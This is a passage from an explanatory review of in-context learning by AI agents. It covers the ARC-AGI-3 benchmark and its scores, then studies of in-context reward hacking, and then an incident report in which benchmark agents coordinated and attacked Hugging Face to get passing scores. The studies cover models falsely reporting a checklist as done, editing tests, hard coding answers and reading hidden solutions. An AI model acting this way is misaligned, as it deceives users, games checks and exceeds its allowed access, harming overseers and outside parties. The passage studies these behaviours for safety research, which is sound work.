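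The advantage also extended to some unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. With LaMer, models completed 81% of the tasks that required cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58% with ordinary training. They completed 50% of the tasks that required finding and placing two objects, compared with 36%. Both kinds of test chore were new combinations but similar to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere.

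Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, extended the approach to opponents whose habits the model has to discover. Their training signal for each trial is the improvement over the previous one. If the rewards in three trials are *R₁*, *R₂* and *R₃*, the signals add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

so, apart from discounting, only the final trial counts and the model can afford to use the earlier ones as experiments. In tic-tac-toe, it trained against a mixture of search programs, players with favourite patterns and random players, without being told which kind it faced. Against one of the search programs, MAGE succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 60% for LaMer and 41% for GiGPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. In a simplified form of poker, it only matched GiGPO.

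Yang and colleagues then tested MAGE against a stronger, almost unbeatable version of the search program. MAGE's draw rate rose from 81% to 100% over successive trials. This opponent was new to MAGE but of a familiar type. In WebShop, MAGE succeeded on 96% of tasks outside the training distribution, compared with 69% for GiGPO. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, it solved 46% of those with three.

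These results have two limitations. First, MAGE's main measure counts a task as solved if any trial so far has succeeded. This figure cannot fall with more trials, so a rising curve does not prove learning, and the comparison with other methods matters more. Second, Yang and colleagues found that LaMer did worse than GiGPO on both Sokoban and WebShop, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite. The two teams used different settings, including whether the model reasoned at length before acting, so the size of the benefit from training across trials remains uncertain.

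None of these experiments required the model to discover its objective. MAGE's Sokoban prompt explains the symbols, the rules and the goal of getting every box onto a target, and its poker prompt tells the model to maximize its chips.

### A benchmark that hides the objective

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on AI reasoning, designed a benchmark that removes this help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games played on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press a few keys, click on cells, or do both. Players are not told what the controls do or how to complete a level.

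The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In LS20, for example, the player has to discover that touching a certain object changes the shape of a key, and that the exit opens only when the shape is right. The second level adds a supply of energy, and the third adds the colour of the key.

The Foundation tells a model in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model still has to find out what counts as winning.

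The designers made the games rely only on basic knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals, and they avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution took 100 lines, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. The designers also tried to make the games unlike existing video games, but the paper describes no equivalent test for that.

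A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions by the agent}}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. In practice, the Foundation stops a run at about five times the human baseline to save money. The formula limits the credit for beating the baseline, in case an agent finds a shortcut the designers missed. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

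The human baseline comes from paid members of the public who had never seen the game. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten completed every level, so an average person might not finish every game.

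Counting actions matters because an agent can complete levels without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program for the six games in an early preview. The program divides the picture into coloured shapes and tries the ones that look most like buttons first. It keeps a map of every state it has reached and always goes to the nearest untried action. It neither learns nor tries to work out the objective, yet in eight-hour runs it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. An agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 5 levels of the three private games, one fewer than random play with the same number of moves.

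Exhaustive search of this kind would score almost nothing under the final rules. If people need 20 actions for a level and a search needs 2,000, the search scores 0.01%. The Foundation also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it made some exceptions for introductory levels.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on 55 games that the Foundation keeps private except when it tests models through their developers' servers. If each game had five levels, an agent would get that score by completing only the first level of about four games at human speed.

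Scores then rose quickly. The Foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives 30.16% for that model. Its page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, published on the same day: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. If Astra completed every level with equal efficiency, and the formula had not changed, 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline, and 99.9% would mean it took about the same number.

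A harness is the program that passes a model each picture, selects which parts of its history the model can see and carries out the model's chosen actions. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the Foundation treats the Standard score as the one to compare. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use context-management features designed by its developer, in this case OpenAI.

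Context management can make such a large difference because these games produce a lot of data. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, about 250 pictures would fill a context of a million tokens. A model that loses its record of an earlier level may have to rediscover how a key works, and the formula penalises every wasted action. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an early remedy from researchers at Duke University, a harness that let a model write programs to search its own history. With the harness, the model completed the three games that the harness's designers had studied, in about as many actions as people needed.

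That result also shows why the Foundation is suspicious of harnesses, which may contain their designers' insights into particular games and so make a model appear more adaptable than it is. On a version of another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's, but on a third game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

This objection is weaker if OpenAI's features only organise memory and contain nothing specific to these games. The weights were presumably the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference must come from what surrounded the model, most plausibly from what it could keep in its context. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models. But people will use these models with whatever memory their developers provide, so the 99.9% score may be a better measure of what a deployed system can learn.

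The 25 public games are no longer a useful test of the best systems. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models with good harnesses now score close to the maximum on them. The Foundation had anticipated this and does not accept scores on public games as evidence of general ability.

### Do the models remember similar games?

A sceptic could explain the rise without any improvement in learning. Language models have encountered an enormous number of games, and their developers may have trained them on many more that resemble the benchmark. A model might then recognise each new game as a variant of one it knows, as in the repertoire view but with a much larger repertoire.

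The Foundation gives this explanation for some of the progress on its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles of coloured cells. It describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle would probably resemble one from training, so the model would have little left to work out for itself.

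As evidence, the Foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention the benchmark and represented colours only as numbers. In its reasoning, the model still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code. This is strong evidence that the model's training included data from the benchmark. It does not show that the training included answers to the hidden puzzles, since the public puzzles use the same colour code.

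ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private games have different and more difficult mechanics. But a developer could still generate many games in the same format and train a model on them. Outside testers cannot see what a company used to train its model, and the Foundation promises only to discount the effects of such training "to the extent possible".

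Liu and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud while playing the public games and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models in three harnesses. Some of the models' reasoning drew on familiar games. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another interpreted a game in terms of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Such comparisons appeared in 22% of the models' runs and 26% of the human runs, so people also relied on what they knew.

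The researchers also checked whether players understood a mechanism before it first operated. People did for 4% of the mechanisms and the models for 7% to 11%, depending on the harness and model. The models' higher rate partly fits the recall explanation, although a player can sometimes guess a mechanism from the picture. But for roughly nine mechanisms in ten, the models showed correct understanding only after the mechanism had operated.

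The models' mistakes are harder to explain by simple recall. In their successful runs, the models drew 593 false conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them. A model that remembered the solution would not need to form and revise so many wrong beliefs. However, all 119 of these runs were on public games and none came from GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot establish how Astra achieved its scores on private games.

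More likely, recall and learning work together. A model that knows Lights Out can guess that a click changes the neighbouring cells, then click once to check. This is still in-context learning, but the model is choosing among mechanisms it can already imagine. This approach suits ARC-AGI-3 because its designers deliberately built the games from familiar kinds of cause and effect. Success on these games is therefore good evidence that a model can handle new combinations of familiar mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new mechanisms.

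Liu and colleagues propose separating recall from learning more sharply by building games whose mechanisms contradict common expectations. For example, a game could look exactly like Lights Out, but each click could change the cells two places away, three turns later. A model that relied on recall would keep applying the familiar rule, while one that learned from results would abandon it.

### Working out what counts as winning

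In the same records, models work out an objective during play. In a game called AR25, a model wrote that it did not yet know the goal. It considered whether to line a shape up with a target or fit it into a template, then used the results of its actions to identify the condition for completing the level. Liu and colleagues found 83 occasions in the models' successful runs when the model had not yet determined the goal, and in 79 of them it had at least one specific candidate. People were uncertain on 57 occasions and had a candidate on 36 of them.

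To score well under the Foundation's formula, an agent therefore has to form a good idea of the objective early and carry it over to later levels. If it had to stumble on the winning condition in every level, it would use far more actions than the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that by September 2026 a frontier model could do this about as efficiently as a typical person who completes the levels, at least with suitable memory. The model was following an instruction to win, so whether an objective inferred in this way is its own goal is a separate question.

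The games were also designed so that players could discover the objective. A designer chose it, put an easy level first to make it apparent, and made the game advance when the player achieved it. The Foundation watched recordings of human players to see where they got stuck, and sent a game back to its developer if fewer than two of the ten could finish it, which would have ruled out objectives too obscure for people to discover.

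Nobody designed the discount that appears on a reserved seat when a payment page times out, or tested whether a visitor could notice it. No new level appears, as one might in a game, when an agent gets the discount. An agent that found the lower price would also need a reason to count it as a success. A customer's request for the cheapest ticket might give it one, but a request for only a window seat would not.

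## Does in-context learning find exploits that nobody intended?

Showing an agent a score can lead it to treat whatever raises the score as a success. Suppose the company behind the booking agent also has it write promotional emails, and shows it how many people click on each one. An accurate email brings 20 clicks and 1 complaint. The next email claims, without anyone having checked, that seats are nearly gone, and brings 60 clicks and 9 complaints. Both results enter the agent's context, so the third email is likely to sound even more urgent. Complaints rise along with clicks, although nobody asked for misleading emails and the agent's weights never change.

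This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. Most research on reward hacking concerns training, where high scores change the weights. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs no training. The model's outputs affect the world, those effects return to its context, and this loop increases both the measured quantity and harmful side effects. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking during use, when a model with fixed weights adapts to feedback.

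### A correct program that gets worse

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a loop of this kind in programming. Their COBALT method trains language models to write a program, see how it does on a test and revise it. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each problem to find out what models do when feedback is wrong. If the task is to double a number, for example, the altered tests might pair 3 with 10 and 5 with 6.

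In one of their cases, the model could receive feedback from four tests, two of them false. Another 16 tests, all correct, stayed hidden and showed whether the program worked. The model's first program passed both of the correct visible tests and all 16 hidden ones. When the model learned that the program had failed one of the false tests, it rewrote the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden ones.

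The researchers tested six models on 184 altered problems, and all six became less accurate as they revised their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse on these problems but kept improving on the original ones, so the false tests must have caused the decline. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test, then change it back when a correct test appeared.

Only some of this behaviour should be called reward hacking. For most of the models, the most common error was to treat their reading of the problem as mistaken and solve a different problem. That looks more like misplaced trust than exploitation. The term better fits hard coding, in which the program checks for one particular input and returns the answer needed to pass the test, regardless of the problem statement.

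### Three explanations for an exploit

When a model uses an exploit, there are at least three ways it could have come to do so:

- **Trial.** The model tried something, saw the result in its context and changed its behaviour.
- **Recall.** The model already knew the exploit from the text it trained on, and recognised a chance to use it.
- **Reinforcement.** Earlier training rewarded this exploit or a similar one, so the tendency to use it is in the weights.

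Only the first is in-context learning from the results of the model's own actions. Three comparisons help to tell it from the others.

| Comparison | Trial | Recall | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt and later attempts | Rare at first, then more common | Can appear at once | Can appear at once |
| With and without feedback | Needs feedback | Can appear without it | Can appear without it |
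| Known exploit and new exploit | Can find both | Finds only known ones | Finds only ones like those that training rewarded |

These comparisons do little to separate recall from reinforcement. For that, researchers can test the same model before and after it trains on rewards.

Mixed cases are likely. A model may already be able to use an exploit but avoid it because its developers trained it to be honest, until repeated failure makes it more likely to use the exploit. Feedback would then change the model's behavior without teaching it a new method.

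### From almost never to 97%

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues compared models' first attempts with later ones in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024). They tested four 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, all trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

In their main task, a user is about to rely on an expensive experiment and asks the model whether everything on a checklist was done. The model was responsible for some of the items and has not done them. It earns a reward of 1 if it makes the list appear complete and −1 if it doesn't. After a low reward, the researchers told the model its score and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in context.

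On the first attempt, GPT-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,240 trials. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of 1,024 trials and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With repeated reflection, GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of 512 episodes, and the rates for the other models were as high as 97%.

The extra chances to find the exploit by luck cannot account for these figures, so something in the context made the exploit more likely. With no successes in 10,240 trials, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would find the exploit in about 0.3% of episodes, well below 2%. Even at o1-mini's rate of 1.1%, ten independent attempts would find it in only about 10% of episodes.

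What the models learned is less clear. The user wanted a yes or a no, and once "no" had scored −1, "yes" was the only answer left. All four models could have written "yes" at the start, and their honesty training is most likely the reason they rarely did. So they probably learned from the feedback that a false report scored better, which is a much smaller discovery than a new method of cheating. The later attempts also differed from the first in several ways, since they came with a record of failure, a score and a request to improve. Setting every score to zero, as Song and colleagues did in ScienceWorld, would help to show how much the score contributed.

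McKee-Reid and colleagues used four other tasks from an earlier study. In the easiest two, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's philosophical views or by overrating bad poems. The third was a variant of the checklist task. Reflection increased gaming by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in all three tasks. In the hardest task, the user asked how many rounds of training had taken place. No file contained the answer, but the model had access to what looked like the code that computed its reward. Reflection alone never led either model to edit that code.

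### When an exploit enters the weights

The same researchers then tested what happens when developers train a model on exploits it has found in context. They generated many outputs from GPT-4o-mini on the first task, kept those that scored above a threshold and trained the model on them. They repeated this with the resulting model on each of the next three tasks. They never trained it on the reward-code task, which served as the final test. One version of the procedure allowed a single attempt at each problem, while the other allowed up to five, with reflection between attempts. Both had the same limit on total generated text.

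In two of three runs with reflection, the trained model very rarely edited its reward code on its first attempt at the final test. It never did so in the runs with single attempts.

However, two of the three single-attempt runs and one of the reflection runs stopped early because they produced too few successful examples to continue. That leaves only two fully trained reflection models to compare with one fully trained single-attempt model, and McKee-Reid and colleagues warn that their small budget limits what anyone can conclude about training at full scale.

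The experiment nonetheless shows how a model may first find an exploit by trial, and how training on its successful outputs can then make the exploit part of its ordinary behaviour. Reflection is a good source of such outputs because it leads to behaviour that single attempts seldom produce. Someone who tested only the finished model would see it cheat on the first attempt and might assume that in-context learning had played no part.

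### Cheating without a failed submission

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found much more cheating before any feedback on a failed submission than the COBALT researchers did. Both teams altered programming tests so that no correct program could pass. But agents in ImpossibleBench could usually edit the test files, whereas models in COBALT could change only their own programs. The agents were instructed to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that an agent had broken the specification. This makes ImpossibleBench a cleaner measure of cheating than COBALT, where a model may believe that a false test is correct.

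GPT-5 passed 76% of impossible tasks taken from real software projects when one test had a wrong expected answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of competition problems with one wrong expected answer. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a test and handled it differently, or that returned a different answer each time they ran.

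Averaged over all the models, agents cheated on 33% of the contradictory software tasks when they could submit only once, and on 38% when they could submit several times and learn which tests had failed. So feedback on failed submissions accounts for only a small part of the cheating.

The agents in the software tasks still had some room for trial, because they had tools for running code. Before its first submission, an agent could run the tests, see a failure and edit the offending line. But editing a test to make it pass is an old trick that programmers often complain about, so a model could easily recall it. Reinforcement during training may also have contributed. Agents generally cheated more when they had more tools, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that this is because developers had trained the models mostly in settings with tools.

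The wording of the instructions affected cheating far more than extra submissions did. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The same change reduced the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from over 85% to 33%. Letting agents hand a task back to a human also cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A high rate of cheating on the first attempt can therefore partly reflect what the context implies about success, as well as what the model learned in training.

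### Training that strengthens the response to feedback

COBALT compares a model before and after training on rewards, which ImpossibleBench does not do. The researchers identified revisions that followed the false tests and had GPT-5 sort them into types. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' labels on 47 of 50 examples. The table gives the counts for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Hard coding | Other types | Total |
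|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 156 | 229 |
| After training with unaltered tests | 435 | 420 | 855 |
| After training that included false tests | 15 | 70 | 85 |

Training with unaltered tests made hard coding six times as common. Training probably did not reward the exploit itself, because the reward depended on the hidden tests, and a program that gives special treatment to one visible test gains little on those. Chen and colleagues suggest that training instead made the models too reliant on test feedback, which improved their programs when the tests were accurate but produced exploits when the tests were false.

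If that is right, the weights supplied a strong response to feedback, and the context determined which exploit that response produced. A reply to the repertoire view needs examples like this, in which training strengthened a way of responding that then had harmful results under conditions absent from training. The example is modest, because a false test differs from a true one only in its contents.

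Training that included false tests removed most of the exploits. By the last revision, the model solved 50.5% of the altered problems, compared with 41.4% without such training. But it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, perhaps because it had become less likely to act on feedback, even when the feedback was correct.

### An exploit that models keep using

In these programming studies, the exploit was usually readily available. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead examines when models first discover an exploit and whether they keep using it. The researchers planted exploits in text games so that they could automatically detect when a model used one. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games, and could access the hidden solution without guessing it. Each model played 20 of these ten-game episodes. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet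 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the exploit, while two other models never did.

The three models often needed several games to find the exploit, and the researchers conclude that discovery requires exploration. But the delay alone does not show that the models learned anything from earlier games. A model with a constant 20% chance of noticing the exploit in each game would also often need several games, and would find it by the fifth game in 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of episodes.

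The models' behavior after the first discovery is better evidence. Once a model had used the exploit, it almost always did so again, at a much higher rate than its overall average. A constant chance per game would not produce this pattern. The weights did not change, so the most plausible cause is the record of the first success in the model's context. In-context learning may therefore help a model repeat an exploit more than it helps the model find one.

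### Nobody has isolated a new exploit

The evidence is weakest for the remaining comparison, between known and new exploits. Lying about a checklist, editing a test and looking up an answer are common in human writing, so a model could have learned each of them in training. The studies show that feedback can make a familiar kind of exploit more frequent, but not that a model can discover a kind that was absent from its training data.

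An experimenter could test this with two copies of the booking site that differ only in what happens when a payment page times out. On one copy, the price of the reserved seat falls, and on the other it rises. A model that relied on recall would treat both copies alike, while a model that learned by trial would start letting the page time out on the first copy and avoid it on the second. A third group of agents could use the first copy with the final price hidden. If the other agents had learned from the price, this group should not start letting the page time out.

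### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone on a practice target, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

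The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. It is hard to know in advance whether a given weakness can be exploited, and ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its targets are impossible. These agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours and spent the following days trying to make the results look legitimate.

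Most of this effort was based on a mistake. The agents had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

To study their reasons, METR took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had AI systems classify what each had written in its reasoning. An agent could have several reasons:

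| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the AI systems they used for analysis made errors and sometimes adopted the studied agents' point of view. Written reasoning may also not fully show what caused an action. Still, the labels broadly agree with the messages. Many agents knew that the attack lay outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

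The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are relevant to influence-seeking, since infrastructure and credentials could be useful for many purposes. But in these records, the agents mostly seem to have wanted access to get a passing score or because it might help the group.

### Why an incident cannot settle the explanation

Some of what the agents knew must have come from their contexts, because their training data could not have included which other agents were running that week or what those agents had found. The agents also tried to learn about their surroundings from evidence in context, and they made mistakes. When their workspaces kept resetting without explanation, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. That theory lost support after others reported resets that did not fit it. Another agent predicted when the next resets would come and was wrong.

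But the incident can't answer the more important question of where the tendency to cheat and to attack outside systems came from, because it lacks the necessary comparisons. The investigators chose most of the records because the agents had used the message board, so they had no matching group of agents that worked without it. Nobody reran the tasks with accurate information about the scorer to see whether the attack would still occur. The agents also didn't receive their scores as they worked, so the incident lacked the loop of attempt, reward and new attempt in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiment. They acted on technical results, messages from one another and guesses about the scorer.

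Recall is an obvious alternative explanation, because a great deal of published text describes breaking into computer systems. Another is reinforcement during earlier training. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases. Agents from other companies have reportedly improvised message boards in other incidents. If earlier training had rewarded cheating or cooperation of this kind, the agents could already have been inclined towards it by July.

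METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder, a news site, reported that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The most direct test would be to put earlier and later versions of the model in the same situation, with and without the message board. The investigators could not run this test even on the version responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to research.

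## Does adapting within an episode amount to having a goal?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score on a task OpenAI had set them. The same network would probably have worked towards something else if given another task. We can naturally say the agents had a goal in either case, but the dispute about influence depends on the narrower question of whether any aim stays the same when the task changes.

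### Four places for a goal

An adaptive policy can get a goal from four places:

1. A description in its input. AdA receives a description of what it has to achieve, such as holding a black cube, and works towards something else when the description changes.
2. A reward signal in its context. Nobody tells Wang and colleagues' bandit network which arm to prefer, so it settles on the arm that has paid.
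3. Clues in the environment. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player has to work out what completes a level.
4. A preference stored in its weights.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a stored preference with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in its training mazes is red, so a preference for doors and a preference for red things would earn the same reward in training. If training produces the preference for red things, the agent may walk past a blue door to reach a red object that is not a door.

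Only a stored preference is a fixed goal, because the other three change with the context while the weights stay the same. One system can combine several of them. For example, a language model playing ARC-AGI-3 is instructed to win, infers what winning means, and may also be reluctant to lie because of its training.

Every goal is arguably partly in the weights, since something there must make AdA act on descriptions at all. In that sense, AdA has a fixed goal, which is to achieve whatever the description specifies. But this kind of fixed goal doesn't give the usual reason for worry. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it new instructions, because new instructions would mean fewer paperclips. A system that pursues whatever its current description specifies has no such reason once a task is over, though it might resist a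 change partway through a task if it could foresee that the change would stop it from finishing.

### Search inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by how it works rather than what it achieves. An optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs this kind of search itself.

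Internal search matters because it could carry a system's competence into new situations. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution. Most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution selected, but people can also plan, so they do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. They also do things that are failures by evolution's standard, such as deciding not to have children. A network that searched for plans could likewise be very capable in an unfamiliar situation while pursuing an objective that its developers never chose.

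A system may be able to pursue something competently without searching through possible plans. For example, a moon lander trained on landing pads that were always red might have learned which thrusters to fire for each position of the red ground below it, without representing a goal or comparing plans. It would still steer skilfully towards red ground over unfamiliar terrain. People are not a clear case of search for a single objective either, since someone who sets out to have a family may later decide to devote their life to public service. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them.

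Search does not require a fixed goal either. A navigation app fits the definition of an optimizer because it compares many routes and picks the one that scores best, but the driver enters a new destination for every journey. If training produced a network that worked like this, the network would be a mesa-optimizer whose goal came from its context.

### The two-step task

The main evidence that meta-reinforcement learning can produce something like planning comes from the psychology task in which each of two moves usually leads to a different second stage. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their DeepMind co-authors returned to this task in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), the paper that Adam Scholl and Rohin Shah later disagreed about.

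In this version, move A leads to stage 1 with 80% probability, and move B leads to stage 2 with the same probability. One stage gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. At the start of each trial, there is a 2.5% chance that the two stages' reward rates swap, so an episode of 100 trials contains two or three swaps on average.

Suppose the agent has no idea which stage is the good one. It chooses A, reaches stage 2, which A rarely leads to, and gets a reward. Stage 2 is now 90% likely to be the good one, or 88% after allowing for a swap before the next trial. Choosing A again would therefore earn a reward about 32% of the time, and choosing B about 68%. A model-based learner, which uses these odds, will tend to switch to B, while a model-free learner will tend to repeat A because it was rewarded.

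The researchers trained a small recurrent network for 10,000 episodes with a model-free algorithm, froze its weights and tested it on 300 more. The network again behaved like a model-based learner. They also examined its reward prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse outcomes were than the network predicted. A model-based planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner did not share accounted for almost none of it.

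This is strong evidence that the network used the structure of the task, but much weaker evidence that it searched through plans. The odds of reaching each stage were the same in every episode, so training could store them in the weights. The network then only had to track which stage was currently the good one and choose the move that usually led there. Even the planner that the researchers used for comparison tracked only that one unknown. Shah's objection to drawing conclusions about search from bandits applies here too.

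If search includes any way of learning quickly, every generally capable system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and we could not learn from any experiment how common mesa-optimizers are. This is a problem for some people's reply that a network that reliably finds good actions must be searching in some sense. A more informative experiment would change where the moves usually lead from one episode to the next, so that the network had to discover the structure as well as use it. Success would show that the network could build a model of the task in context, but researchers would still have to look inside it to find out whether it compared plans.

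### Evidence from inside networks

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, did look inside, in a simpler setting. They trained transformers to predict the next element of artificial sequences and found that the networks had learned an optimization method. Liang and Lai's transformer had learned its algorithm by copying it, but here prediction alone was enough.

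In the simplest case, each element *s* is a fixed multiple of the one before, apart from noise. The network behaves as though it were looking for the multiplier Φ that fits the sequence so far with the smallest squared error:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi\, s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

It reduces this error by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes Φ in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, in which each element is double the one before. With Φ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, three steps move Φ to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. The predicted next element goes from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching the correct answer of 8.

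A network with a single layer of simplified attention carried out one such step almost exactly. In standard seven-layer transformers, the prediction error fell with more context in nearly the same way as it did for seven steps of an improved version of the method. The researchers could also read the next element from the network's internal activity more accurately at later layers, as expected if each layer improves the answer.

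These networks plausibly qualify as mesa-optimizers under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which includes learning algorithms that search through possible parameters. (A strict reader could object that the networks perform steps that reduce the squared error without explicitly representing it.) But the networks optimize how well a formula fits the numbers they have already received. They have no preference about which numbers come next, and their predictions do not affect the sequence. So a network can contain an optimizer without having a goal in the sense that matters for influence.

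Large language models show signs of computing values as well as predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as it solved three simple reinforcement learning problems in context. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, and found features that closely matched temporal difference errors, the δ in the SARSA update. Altering these features changed the model's calculation of errors and action values, so the features played a causal role in the computation.

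The model tracked how rewards compared with expectations, which is striking because it had only been trained to predict text. However, the rewards came from the prompt, so the finding supports the view that a language model can follow a reward signal in its context but provides little evidence about preferences in its weights.

Other researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Xu and Rivera that trains classifiers on the activity of networks that learned from either sparse or dense training signals. The method assumes that sparse signals make a network goal-directed. Even if this is right, such a classifier does not identify the goal or its source. Better evidence for a fixed goal would be a feature that represents an outcome, stays active under many different instructions, and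 changes what the system pursues when researchers alter it.

### Control without search

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which he thought left out many powerful systems. He distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process, such as training a neural network, can try many options, find out how good each one is, and keep only the best. A control process gets one attempt and has to adjust as it goes. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight, so it uses its sensors to correct its path.

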